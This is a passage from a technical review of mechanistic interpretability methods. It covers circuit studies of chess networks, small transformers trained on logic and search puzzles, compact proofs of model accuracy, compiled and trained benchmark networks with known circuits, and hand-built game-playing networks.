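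Lin and colleagues also compared the 100 most influential features for the network's two most probable moves. The overlap averaged 7.1 per cent, and only 1.6 per cent when the network gave one move a clearly higher probability. They take this as evidence that BT4 evaluates moves in parallel. The low overlap may be partly due to the network's design, since it computes each move's score from the activations on two squares. The overlap rises to 13.7 per cent when both moves start from the same square.

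Their tests would be stronger with a placebo like the one in the study of pins. Researchers could copy an unrelated feature of the same strength to h7 and check whether the mate's probability still falls.

### Knight forks at different skill levels

How much a circuit matters can also depend on settings unrelated to the position. Litman studied forks in Maia-3 by changing the model's skill input while keeping its weights the same. A short program labelled a move as a fork if it captured nothing and the moved piece landed on an adequately defended square, attacking the opponent's king and queen at once.

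From the ablations of Maia-3's attention heads, Litman calculated the average depth of the effect on each move:

$$\bar{\ell} = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, m_\ell}{\sum_\ell m_\ell}$$

where $m_\ell$ is the total change in the move's score from ablating the heads in layer $\ell$ one at a time. When the skill input rose from 700 to 2500, the average depth for knight forks increased by 0.88 layers in this eight-layer network. For pawn, bishop and rook forks, it increased by 0.52 to 0.55 layers. These results come from positions where the fork was the network's top move at every skill level.

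Litman then edited the boards so that the same knight move only gave check or only attacked the queen. The increase was 0.40 layers for the check alone and 0.34 for the attack on the queen alone, compared with 0.86 for the full fork in the same test. The comparison is useful because the rest of the position changes little.

Every kind of move shifts somewhat deeper. Even knight blunders shift by 0.32 layers, although their probability falls by more than half as skill rises. Growing confidence in a good move therefore cannot fully explain the effect, and only the shift beyond that seen for other moves is specific to forks.

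Two heads, one in layer 5 and one in layer 7, account for much of this. At the highest skill level, they produce 30 per cent of the ablation effect for knight forks, and the one in layer 5 attends to squares a knight's move away. A head in layer 2 contributes about the same amount at every skill level. A researcher who studied only low skill levels could identify the layer 2 head but underestimate how much the other two contribute at higher levels.

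Litman's results do not show that a higher skill setting makes the network look further ahead. Litman also measured how much more the solutions to chess puzzles shifted than the network's best other move. This extra shift did not grow with the length of the solution. It was 0.15 layers for mates in one, 0.10 for mates in two and 0.12 for mates in three, with overlapping margins of error.

### Tracking the board from a list of moves

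Leela and Maia-3 receive the board as input, but a language model trained on written chess games has to work out the position from the moves. Karvonen's *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) uses linear probes to investigate how such a model represents the board. Mei's *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations* proposes an algorithm by which a small transformer computes the board from the game's text.

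The rules of chess give the correct board after every move, so researchers can fully check a model's board state against them, but the rules do not determine how the model computes that state. It could update the whole board after each move, or it could look up the last piece to land on each square and check whether that piece has since left.

Castling and en passant captures could help to show whether a model applies the full rules or only looks up the squares named in the text. The notation for castling names no squares, although two pieces move, and an en passant capture removes a pawn from a square that the move does not name. A model that only looked up named squares would get these boards wrong. A proposed algorithm should therefore predict which squares the model misrepresents and after which moves, as well as which boards it gets right.

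### Puzzle solutions, engine scores and exact results

These studies use different standards of correctness. Lichess uses computer analysis to choose its puzzles, and for a forced mate or a large gain of material the solution is almost certainly right. This standard is less suitable for positions with several good moves. The corrupted boards used for patching have no independent standard, since Jenner and colleagues accepted them based on how Leela's output changed. Rules such as Litman's identify forks exactly but do not determine whether a fork is the best move.

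Tablebases would provide exact results for both kinds of board. They would also identify every winning move, which matters even in simple endings. For example, suppose White has a king on e5 and a pawn on e3, the Black king is on e7, and it is White's move. Pushing the pawn wins. Moving the king to d5 or f5 also wins, because the king stays on a key square. If the answer key listed only the pawn move, an intervention that switched the network to one of these king moves would look harmful.

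A researcher could avoid this by measuring the probability of all winning moves together:

$$L = \log\frac{P_W}{1 - P_W}, \qquad P_W = \sum_{m \in W} \pi(m)$$

where $W$ is the set of moves that keep the win. A fall in $L$ means that the network has become more likely to give away the win, and not just that it prefers a different way to win.

If Leela abandons a move on a corrupted board, the move may have stopped winning, or the network may have made a mistake. A tablebase can distinguish these cases. It can also supply corrupted control boards on which the move still wins. If patching from the control boards has just as large an effect, the effect probably depends on something other than whether the line works.

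It also matters here whether moves are judged by result or by distance to mate. In the rook ending with the White king on b5, the rook on c1 and the Black king on b8, White mates in two by moving the king to b6. If the rook starts on d1 instead, Black can answer the king move by going to c8, so the move still wins but no longer mates in two. If the network then gives the king move a lower probability, that would be a mistake judged by result but could be reasonable judged by distance to mate.

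Tablebases could also test look-ahead more specifically. A researcher could collect pairs of boards where the same first move wins and Black has the same best reply, but White then needs a different third move to keep the win. If the probe detects the third move, its prediction should differ between the two boards. Patching both landing squares from one board to the other should also change the predicted third move, but affect the probability of the first move much less.

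In studies of discarded solutions, using a complete list of tablebase positions would remove the bias towards puzzles with aggressive answers. Researchers could count how often the last layer replaces a winning move with a drawing one and how often it does the opposite. They could do the same for steering, including in positions where a sacrifice would give up the win. Strong Leela networks make few mistakes in small endings, but tablebases contain enough positions to find thousands of these mistakes.

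Corrupting a position by adding a pawn requires starting with six pieces or fewer, because the complete tables stop at seven. Tablebase positions also have no game history, though the version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues fine-tuned does not need one. A bigger concern is that small endings probably contain fewer of the sacrifices and recaptures where L12H12 matters most. Researchers would first have to check whether the heads that seem to perform look-ahead in puzzles have any effect in these endings.

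## Testing explanations on puzzles with machine-checked answers

Leela's network is so large that circuit studies have explained only parts of it. Researchers have come closer to complete explanations of small networks trained on logic and search puzzles. A program can check the answers to these puzzles and measure a network's accuracy, but explanations of how the network finds its answers need separate tests.

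### A transformer that solves 2-SAT

Solving a 2-SAT puzzle means deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that every clause is true. Each clause joins two conditions with "or", as in "$x_0$ or not $x_1$". In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer transformer on formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables. The solver Z3 supplied the correct answers, and the network matched them on 99.76 per cent of new formulas.

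Palumbo and colleagues concluded that this network solves 2-SAT by brute force, although efficient methods exist. Brute force is feasible here because five variables have only 32 possible assignments. In their account, the first layer gathers the two conditions of each clause in one place. In the second layer, 34 neurons test the formula against particular assignments, and the network outputs "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active enough.

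To test this account, the researchers divided the network and the explanation into matching steps. Let $T_i$ be step $i$ of the network $T$, $T_{\le i}$ its first $i$ steps and $T_{>i}$ the rest. The same notation applies to the explanation $H$. The network works with activations and the explanation with clauses and truth values, so the test needs a function $\alpha_i$ that turns activations into these symbols and a function $\gamma_i$ that turns the symbols into activations. Each of the four axioms requires an equation to hold for at least a fraction $1-\epsilon$ of inputs $x$.

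| Axiom | Equation |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | $\alpha_i(T_{\le i}(x)) = H_{\le i}(\alpha_0(x))$ |
| Component equivalence | $\alpha_i(T_{\le i}(x)) = H_i(\alpha_{i-1}(T_{\le i-1}(x)))$ |
| Prefix replaceability | $T(x) = T_{>i}(\gamma_i(H_{\le i}(\alpha_0(x))))$ |
| Component replaceability | $T(x) = T_{>i}(\gamma_i(H_i(\alpha_{i-1}(T_{\le i-1}(x)))))$ |

The equivalence axioms compare the explanation's intermediate results with the network's. The replaceability axioms put the explanation's result back into the network and check that the final answer stays the same. The prefix versions run the explanation from the start, so errors can build up, while the component versions test a single step from the network's own activations. When Palumbo and colleagues deliberately corrupted 1 per cent of the clauses in the explanation's first step, only the prefix tests detected the effect on later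 steps.

The simpler of the two descriptions tested for the 34 neurons gives each neuron a short list of assignments and predicts that the neuron is active if any assignment on its list satisfies the formula. The other uses decision trees, in which some assignments can also switch a neuron off. The table gives the upper confidence limits for $\epsilon$, which are the same for the prefix and component versions of these tests.

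| | Reading the clauses | Neurons, simple lists | Neurons, decision trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate result differs | 0.004% | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Network's answer changes | 4.2% | 0.29% | 1.3% |

An intermediate result counts as different if any of the 34 neurons doesn't match. The decision trees describe the neurons better by this measure, but the simple lists preserve more of the network's answers.

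The simple lists together include all 32 assignments, so they form a perfect 2-SAT solver, which disagrees with the network only when the network is wrong. Any other perfect solver would agree with the network equally often, even an efficient one that never tries all the assignments. The decision trees omit two assignments, so they wrongly reject formulas whose only solutions are among those two. A researcher who compared only final answers would therefore choose the simple lists, which are the worse description of the neurons.

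Even the better description simplifies how the neurons combine. Palumbo and colleagues counted a neuron as active above 0.5, but set active neurons to 2 when they put the explanation's results back into the network. Without this boost, 25 per cent of answers changed with the decision trees and 13.5 per cent with the simple lists. The explanation treats a single active neuron as always enough for "satisfiable", while the real network probably adds up several weakly active ones.

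Palumbo and colleagues consider their axioms necessary but perhaps not sufficient. If the translations can be arbitrary functions, a false explanation can pass because the translations can perform the calculations it gets wrong. Restricting the translations to simple functions, such as linear ones, makes this harder.

### Finding a path through a tree

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer network to find paths in trees with 16 nodes. The input lists the tree's connections, the root and a goal. Only one path joins the root to the goal, so a program can easily check the answer. But searching down from the root and climbing up from the goal produce the same path, so a correct answer does not show which method the network used.

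The network found the whole path in 99.7 per cent of 15,000 new trees. According to Brinkmann and colleagues, the first layer stores each connection at the position of its lower node. Each later layer can then look up the connection that ends at the current node and move up one level.

They tested this with causal scrubbing, which swaps activations that should mean the same thing if the explanation is right. For example, layer 3 should, according to the explanation, store the node two levels above the goal, so copying in that layer's attention output from another tree with the same node in that place should not hurt performance. Such swaps preserved nearly all of the network's performance when the goal was up to five steps away.

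Five layers can climb only five levels, so the explanation implies that the network needs another mechanism for longer paths. Brinkmann and colleagues found that the network also climbs from other nodes in parallel, stores these partial paths at positions it no longer needs, such as commas, and then joins them. Replacing the stored activations with those from another tree had no effect when the goal was up to four steps away, very little effect at five steps, and a significant effect beyond that. This matches the predicted limit and is strong evidence for the explanation.

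The account is less complete for long paths. Swapping the outputs of the last two layers on these paths made the network give wrong answers with high confidence, so those layers do more than climb the tree. They also favour any child of the current node that has children of its own, which is a reasonable guess when the goal is far away. The network was trained on shuffled lists of connections, but the analysis covers only lists ordered from the leaves up to the root. For other orders, Brinkmann and colleagues report only preliminary signs of a similar mechanism.

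### Plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The player cannot pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Finding a solution can be very hard, but a program can check one by replaying the moves.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent whose network has no built-in model of the game. The network keeps a grid of activations that matches the board and updates it several times before each move. The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer to each.

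The labels came from the agent's later moves, so they recorded what it did, whether or not it solved the puzzle. The probes did far better than probes trained on the raw board. Their predictions also improved when the agent had to wait five turns before moving. The predicted routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.

To test whether the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues made two sets of 200 levels, each set from 25 designs. In one set the agent could walk a short or long route, and in the other it could push a box along a short or long route. They added the probe's direction for "never" along the short route, and its direction for the desired move at the start of the long route. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

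| Layer | Agent's route changed | Random control | Box's route changed | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This test is demanding because the level must be solved, and merely disrupting the agent would not achieve that. However, the random controls varied widely, with standard deviations between 33 and 38 percentage points for the agent's route, so a comparison with only one random control could have been very misleading.

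Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, analysed a network of the same type and read its plans without probes. Each of its 96 channels is a grid of activations, and 59 of them represent future movement. One, for example, is active on squares from which the agent will push a box to the right. Clearing what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent. Clearing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5 per cent, and clearing a random 37 of the 59 reduced it by 41.3 per cent.

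They then tried to make the agent choose a different move in 10,000 situations by changing either these channels or the activations along probe directions.

| What they changed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Box-movement channels | 86.3 ± 2.1% |
| Box-movement probe | 82.5 ± 2.5% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2 ± 2.1% |
| Agent-movement probe | 20.7 ± 0.7% |
| Channels for the next action | 98.9 ± 0.4% |

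Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that probes find a predictive representation rather than a causal one. The results support this for the agent's movement, but the margins for box movement overlap. The next-action channels have the highest score partly because they feed almost directly into the output, so changing them reveals little about planning.

Once Taufeeque and colleagues knew which channels hold the plan, they could also interpret some of the weights between them. Some weights extend a route one square at a time. Walls produce negative values, which can travel back along a blocked route and erase it. Other weights make competing directions suppress each other. In a level with two equally good routes, removing the weights between "down" and "right" left both routes active.

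In another test, they multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, and an agent trained only on 10 × 10 boards solved a 40 × 40 level. It was just one level, but the change followed directly from their account of how the network builds long routes.

### Sudoku and mazes

A probe can fail because the researcher has divided up the puzzle differently from the network, as happened with black and white discs in Othello. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026), Kniazev and Fijalkow found a similar case in Sudoku. They trained an eight-layer transformer on step-by-step solutions from a solver program, and it completed 97.5 per cent of 150,000 new grids correctly. Probes for the digit in each cell reached only 80 per cent accuracy, but probes for whether a digit already appeared in a given row, column or box were perfect in the middle layers.

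In 300 grids, Kniazev and Fijalkow edited the activations as if the digit the network was about to place were already in that cell's row, column and box. The network's first choice changed 99 per cent of the time. With edits at layers 3 and 4, 73 to 76 per cent of the new choices were valid on the real grid. Some of the invalid ones may come from the edit, which represents an impossible grid where a digit is marked as already placed but no cell contains it.

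They also found neurons in the last layer that each respond when a particular cell has only one possible digit left. A short program can check exactly when this is true. But a digit may also be forced because it fits nowhere else in a row, and both reasons can lead to the same correct move. To tell them apart, a researcher would need grids where only one applies.

Changing one detail of a puzzle can also change its solution. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) describes a search for sparse autoencoder features that represent openings between neighbouring cells. Comparing mazes with and without an opening was unreliable because the opening could change the correct path, and so change the features for the path too. The study instead used decision trees to find the features that best predicted each opening.

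### Turning an explanation into a proof

The tests described so far use samples of inputs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead used explanations to prove how accurate a network is across all possible inputs. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. In their account, the attention a number receives grows about 3.4-fold each time the number increases by one. The network therefore attends mostly to the largest number and copies that number to the output.

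Each proof consists of a program that calculates a number $b$ from the network's weights, a record of running it, and a mathematical argument that $b$ never exceeds the true accuracy. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length mainly by the number of arithmetic operations the program needs. The simplest useful proof runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs, which gives the exact accuracy without any explanation of how the network works.

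A shorter proof uses the network's structure. The network is right on a given input if it is right on a set of simpler inputs made from the same numbers. Each simpler input has at most three different values, which are the largest number, the last number and one other. Even shorter proofs group together all numbers well below the largest and assume the worst case for them.

| Proof | Operations, approximately | Guaranteed accuracy, average |
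|---|---|---|
| Check every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Also group the small numbers | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of combining worst cases | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

The second proof needs about four million times fewer operations than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Making the proof another 16 times shorter lowers the guarantee by 25 points. The networks' actual accuracy is the same in every row.

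The last two rows show that the guarantee also depends on how well the proof is written. Suppose a score is the sum of $f(x,y)$ and $g(y,z)$. Finding the smallest value of each part separately is quick, but the two minimums may require different values of $y$, which can never occur together. If $f$ is 10 whenever $g$ is 0 and the reverse, the sum is always 10, but the separate minimums add up to 0. Gross and colleagues reduce this problem by moving $\bar g(y)$, the average of $g$ over $z$, into the first part:

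$$\min_{x,y,z}\,[f(x,y)+g(y,z)] \;\ge\; \min_{x,y}\,[f(x,y)+\bar g(y)] + \min_{y,z}\,[g(y,z)-\bar g(y)]$$

This works well when $g$ depends mostly on $y$, and here it doubles the guaranteed accuracy at about the same cost.

The accuracy guarantee is certain, but it supports the explanation only indirectly. A short proof based on a badly wrong explanation would be unlikely to give a high guarantee. Consistent with this, when Gross and colleagues used the same proof on different networks, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks whose attention fitted the explanation more closely.

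However, a good explanation can give a poor guarantee. Attention scores in these networks come from multiplying several matrices. Simplifying the final product caused only a small error, but simplifying each matrix separately made the guarantee useless, because the proof had to cover the worst possible combination of the small errors. Gross and colleagues expect this to be a major obstacle for larger networks.

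### From accuracy to mechanism

Later work has used compact proofs to compare rival explanations. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Earlier researchers had proposed two algorithms to explain how such networks work. Wu and colleagues required their checking program to return a valid lower bound on the network's accuracy even if the explanation it received was false.

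Their own explanation combines elements of the earlier two. Using it, they proved that 45 per cent of the networks were at least 95 per cent accurate, three times faster than by checking every input. They could not get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone. This favours the new explanation for the networks with high guarantees, but failing to find a proof does not show that the older explanations are false.

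Researchers have also written compact proofs for networks with more complicated parts. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies networks that add numbers and keep the remainder after division by a fixed number. It shows that the neurons in a layer earlier studies had treated as a black box approximate an integral, and uses this to bound the layer's error. But people still have to write such proofs by hand, and *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies this as the main obstacle to using them on larger models. It suggests building proofs from crosscoders, a type of feature dictionary whose features are shared across layers.

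Other researchers try to prove statements about a circuit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) finds circuits in vision networks and proves that they agree with the full network throughout a continuous range of inputs, which testing individual examples could never cover. Agreement on outputs is still weaker than agreement on each internal step, as the 2-SAT explanations illustrate.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) also checks whether each connection in a circuit is necessary, on tasks such as closing quotation marks and choosing the right type of bracket. Somani verified the circuits directly in small networks, but in a network the size of GPT-2, an early language model, replaced attention heads with short programs and adjusted how the rest of the network uses their results. The proofs therefore apply to the altered network, and only for a specified set of inputs.

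## Networks whose mechanism is known by construction

Every test so far has started from a trained network and tried to establish how it works. Researchers can also choose an algorithm and build a network that carries it out. They then know the mechanism and can check whether an interpretability method recovers it.

Without a key, circuit-discovery methods are hard to compare. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, define the usual faithfulness score of a circuit $C$ in a network $N$ as

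$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(N) - m(\emptyset)}$$

where $m$ measures how strongly the network favours one answer over another. For $m(C)$, researchers replace the activations of everything outside the circuit, and for $m(\emptyset)$ they replace those of every component. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole network, but nobody knows the best score that a circuit of a given size could reach. According to Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, changing how the other activations are replaced can even reverse the ranking of discovery methods. With a known circuit, a researcher can simply count the connections that a method found, missed or wrongly included.

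### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns short programs written in RASP into transformer weights. RASP is a language whose instructions correspond to what a transformer can do. Some instructions act on each position in a sequence separately, as feed-forward layers do, while others select positions and average their values, as attention does.

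One example program calculates what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For the sequence x, a, c, x, the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Tracr turns the program into a graph of operations and works out which values each operation can produce. It translates each operation into a feed-forward block or an attention head, using a library of hand-designed parts, and arranges these in layers so that each result is computed before a later part uses it. The layers read from and write to a shared list of numbers at each position, called the residual stream. Tracr gives each variable its own slots in this list, then sets the weights that connect them.

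The compiled example has 14 slots, 12 of which encode the input. A feed-forward layer writes a 1 in the thirteenth slot wherever the letter is "x". An attention head then averages that slot over the positions so far and writes the result, the fraction of letters that are "x", in the fourteenth. A researcher knows in advance that a probe for this fraction should do much better after the attention head than before it, and that removing the head should stop the network from computing it.

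Unlike most trained networks, compiled networks have mostly zero weights and a separate slot for each variable. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by training a compression of the residual stream while keeping all other weights fixed. The example program then needed only six numbers per position instead of 14. A compressed sorting network also remained almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs no longer matched the original's (the average cosine similarity was about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match). It had apparently begun to store each item's target position as a single number instead of using one slot per possible position. Because compression had changed part of the mechanism, the program no longer described it exactly.

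### Training a network to follow a circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead trained transformers to follow the circuits of compiled ones. Their collection, *InterpBench*, contains 86 networks, nearly all of which perform small tasks such as counting letters or removing duplicates.

The training relies on activation patching. Let $I(M; b, s, V)$ be the output of model $M$ on input $b$ when component $V$ has the activation it would have on input $s$. If $H$ is the compiled network, $N$ the new one and $y_b$ the correct answer, training reduces three losses:

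$$\begin{aligned} L_1 &= \text{Loss}\big(I(H; b, s, V),\; I(N; b, s, \Pi(V))\big) \\ L_2 &= \text{Loss}\big(y_b,\; I(N; b, s, U)\big) \\ L_3 &= \text{Loss}\big(y_b,\; N(b)\big) \end{aligned}$$

Here $\Pi(V)$ is the part of $N$ assigned to do $V$'s job, and $U$ is a component outside the circuit. $L_1$ makes the two networks respond the same way to patching. For example, if the input is "a a" but the component that detects "x" receives its activations from "x x", both networks should output 1 at each position. $L_2$ requires that patching a component outside the circuit leaves the answer unchanged, and $L_3$ rewards ordinary accuracy. In networks trained with an earlier method that lacked $L_2$, components outside the intended circuit often affected the output.

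In the 16 main networks, patching a component outside the circuit changed the answer on at most 9 per cent of inputs, and usually on none. But in one network, zeroing a typical outside component changed the answer on 75 per cent of inputs. When Gupta and colleagues replaced the activations of all outside components with their averages at once, accuracy on the classification tasks ranged from 63 to 100 per cent. They point out that zeroing is widely considered unreliable, but acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely correct. The known circuits are most reliable as ground truth for the kind of patching used in training.

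They then tested several circuit-discovery methods. ACDC removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output too much. Subnetwork probing learns which components or connections it can switch off. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of patching the connection from $u$ to $v$ with a gradient:

$$s(u \to v) = (x_u - x'_u)^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_v}$$

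where $x_u$ and $x'_u$ are the activations of $u$ on the original and altered inputs, and $L$ measures performance on the task. A variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs, in the manner of integrated gradients.

The area under the ROC curve measures how well each method ranked the circuit's connections above the others. The table compares ACDC with the other methods on this measure.

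| Compared with | Chance that ACDC's score is higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.91 | 0.00006 |
| Subnetwork probing, components | 0.74 | 0.0004 |
| EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Subnetwork probing, connections | 0.54 | 0.03 |

ACDC is clearly better than EAP and component-level probing on these networks. The order of the top three methods is uncertain because the chances in the last two rows are close to one half.

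Earlier comparisons mostly used circuits that people had found by hand, and they had not shown whether ACDC or subnetwork probing was better. One standard circuit, in GPT-2, predicts which of two names completes a sentence. Gupta and colleagues found that some components outside this published circuit affected the answer more than some inside it, so a method that disagreed with the published circuit could have been right.

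### Agents that explain a known circuit

After finding a circuit, researchers still have to explain what its parts do. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, built a benchmark for this step from 84 of the InterpBench circuits. They traced each of 163 components back to its line in the original program, then gave it a short description and one of five role labels. In the fraction example, the feed-forward layer is labelled an "indicator" and the attention head an "aggregator".

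The agents receive the circuit and five examples of inputs and outputs. For each component, they inspect the activations, propose a role and write code to test it by intervening on the network. They can try up to three hypotheses. Two language models grade the descriptions, and the lower grade counts.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role labels | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
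| Quality of descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Overall task identified | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The label scores are inflated because the most common label, "mapper", applies to 72 of the 163 components. An agent that always chose it would score 44 per cent. Descriptions are harder, and even the best agents scored only about 0.6 on them.

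Human raters judged that GPT-5.4 designed the best tests on a sample of 17 components, but its code failed almost half the time. Failed code and incomplete tests caused more problems than poor hypotheses did. The three larger models nearly always based their hypotheses on what they had observed.

An agent can also identify a circuit's task without studying its mechanism. Khan and colleagues compared their system with Claude Code, a general coding agent, on 31 circuits, with both running on the same underlying model. Each identified 77 per cent of the tasks, though Khan and colleagues' system described the components better. Claude Code intervened on the network in only 15 cases, and in four it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network. Naming the task is therefore weak evidence that an agent understands the circuit.

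### Ten hand-specified game networks

The InterpBench tasks have known mechanisms but are not games. Garrido Merchán's November 2026 study provides both a known mechanism and an exact solution of the game. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the weights of the main networks and could run code while doing so. It built them from a few kinds of logic gate, using units that replace negative numbers with zero. For inputs that are 0 or 1, these include

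$$\begin{aligned} \text{AND}(x_1, \dots, x_k) &= \text{ReLU}(x_1 + \cdots + x_k - (k-1)) \\ \text{XOR}(a, b) &= \text{ReLU}(a+b) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(a+b-1) \end{aligned}$$

Another gate recognises a single stored position. For example, $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 + x_3 - 1)$ is 1 for the input 101 and 0 for every other three-bit input. To choose a move, a network adds up points for the rules that each move satisfies. Each rule is worth at least 100 times as much as the next, so a lower-priority rule cannot outweigh a higher one.

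The Nim network handles three piles of up to seven objects. It applies the exclusive-or rule directly, computing $X$, the exclusive-or of the pile sizes, and then a target size of $p_i \oplus X$ for each pile $p_i$. It gives the highest scores to moves that reduce a pile to its target. In most of the other small games, rules give the right move in most positions, and stored exceptions override them in the rest.

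| Game | Positions checked | Stored exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Nim, three piles | 512 | 0 |
| Wythoff's game, two piles | 64 | 57 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 4,520 | 80 |
| Dots and Boxes, 2 × 2 | 4,095 | 556 |
| Connect Four, 4 × 5, three in a row | 104,399 | 751 |
| Othello, 4 × 4 | 53,651 | 2,537 |

All six networks play perfectly, and Garrido Merchán confirmed this against separately written solvers by checking every reachable position.

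Wythoff's game is two-pile Nim in which a player may also take the same number of objects from both piles. It too has a formula for perfect play, but the formula uses the golden ratio, which is irrational. Garrido Merchán argues that no fixed-size circuit of these gates can apply the formula to piles of every size, so the network stores its answers. Dots and Boxes needs many exceptions because a player should sometimes decline a box to gain more later.

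Two more networks play Connect Four and Othello on standard boards, which have too many positions to check. The Connect Four network beat random opponents in at least 99 per cent of games, and the Othello network did so in at least 86 per cent. They lost all 1,600 games against programs that search three or four turns ahead.

The last two networks play the endgames of king and rook against a lone king, and king and queen against a lone king. Garrido Merchán checked them against tables computed by retrograde analysis, then played 3,000 games with each against an opponent that always chose the reply worst for the network.

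| | King and rook | King and queen |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with the network to move | 175,168 | 144,508 |
| Legal move chosen | 100% | 100% |
| Mate in one played when available | 84.9% | 100% |
| Move shortens the distance to mate | 6.99% | 39.06% |
| Full games won | 0.57% | 9.13% |

The distance measure counts slower wins as failures, but the full games confirm that the networks do fail. The rook network lost its rook for nothing in 58.5 per cent of games. The queen network never lost its queen, but in about 91 per cent of games it failed to mate within three times as many moves as the longest win requires.

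Garrido Merchán attributes these failures to the lack of search, since a fixed network cannot try out a sequence of moves. But a network can win these endings without search. In a separate attempt at the same tasks, Claude Opus 5 built a network with the tablebase's distances to mate written into its weights. It forces mate from every position in both endings, in at most 16 moves with the rook and 10 with the queen. The rule-based networks from the same attempt force mate against every defence from only 8.66 and 29.16 per cent of positions.

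The failure therefore lies in the compact rules that the language models found. Garrido Merchán accepts that a network of this type can represent perfect play, and does not rule out a better set of rules. Training can also produce a reliable network without anyone writing a table into it. The stronger Leela network in Haque's study, playing without search, kept every win with king and queen against king, although the test did not penalise slow wins.

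Hand-specified networks still need checking. In another attempt, both the network and its checking program wrongly treated the lone king's capture of an undefended rook as illegal. The exhaustive test missed the error because it checked only whether a move was legal in a fixed position. The error appeared only when the network played whole games.

### How the game networks could test interpretability methods

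Garrido Merchán calls this way of building networks the "mirror image" of mechanistic interpretability, but did not run any interpretability methods on the networks. They would be useful for testing such methods because a researcher can look up both the right move and the computation that produced the network's move.

The Nim network would allow a precise test of a circuit method. With piles of 3, 4 and 6, $X$ is 1 and the network reduces the 3 to 2. If a researcher patches in the activations for $X = 4$ from another position and leaves the rest of the network alone, the targets become 7, 0 and 2. A pile of 3 cannot grow to 7, so the network should now either remove the pile of 4 or reduce the 6 to 2. If the method has correctly found where $X$ is stored, patching there should produce this change.

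A second network could store all 512 Nim positions and the same moves, with one hidden unit for each position. A linear probe for losing positions, trained on all 512, would be perfect even though this network never computes an exclusive-or, because the probe could learn a separate weight for each unit. A probe trained on only half the positions would have learned nothing about the units for the other half, so it could not identify the losing ones. A probe trained on the part of the Nim circuit that holds $X$ should still work on positions it was not trained on. Testing probes on unseen positions would therefore distinguish the two networks, even though their moves are identical.

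The stored exceptions would test whether a method can detect rare mechanisms. In the small Connect Four network, an explanation that described only the rules would predict a correct move in 99.28 per cent of positions. A random sample of 1,000 positions would include about seven where the exceptions matter, so a method that averages over positions could easily miss them. A researcher could instead test the method on the 751 positions where the exceptions are known to be active.

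A researcher can trace the causes of the endgame networks' mistakes. The rook network misses mate in 228 of the 1,512 positions where mate is available. For each miss, the researcher can calculate which rules gave the wrong move its higher score, then check whether an attribution or circuit method identifies the same rules.

### Are built networks too unlike trained ones?

A method could succeed on a built network only because the network is orderly. Compiled networks store each variable separately, while trained networks often spread many features across the same activations. Garrido Merchán's networks also contain weights that differ by powers of ten, so one rule could dominate any score based on effect size. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating tests on compiled networks as a minimum standard for a method.

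InterpBench was designed to answer this objection, and there is some evidence that it helps. On one task, Gupta and colleagues found that the weight distribution of their network diverged from that of an ordinarily trained network by 0.16, compared with 6.87 for the compiled network. They also removed the components that ACDC rejected at various thresholds and tracked how accuracy changed. The InterpBench results had a correlation of 0.80 with those for ordinary networks, compared with 0.57 for the compiled networks.

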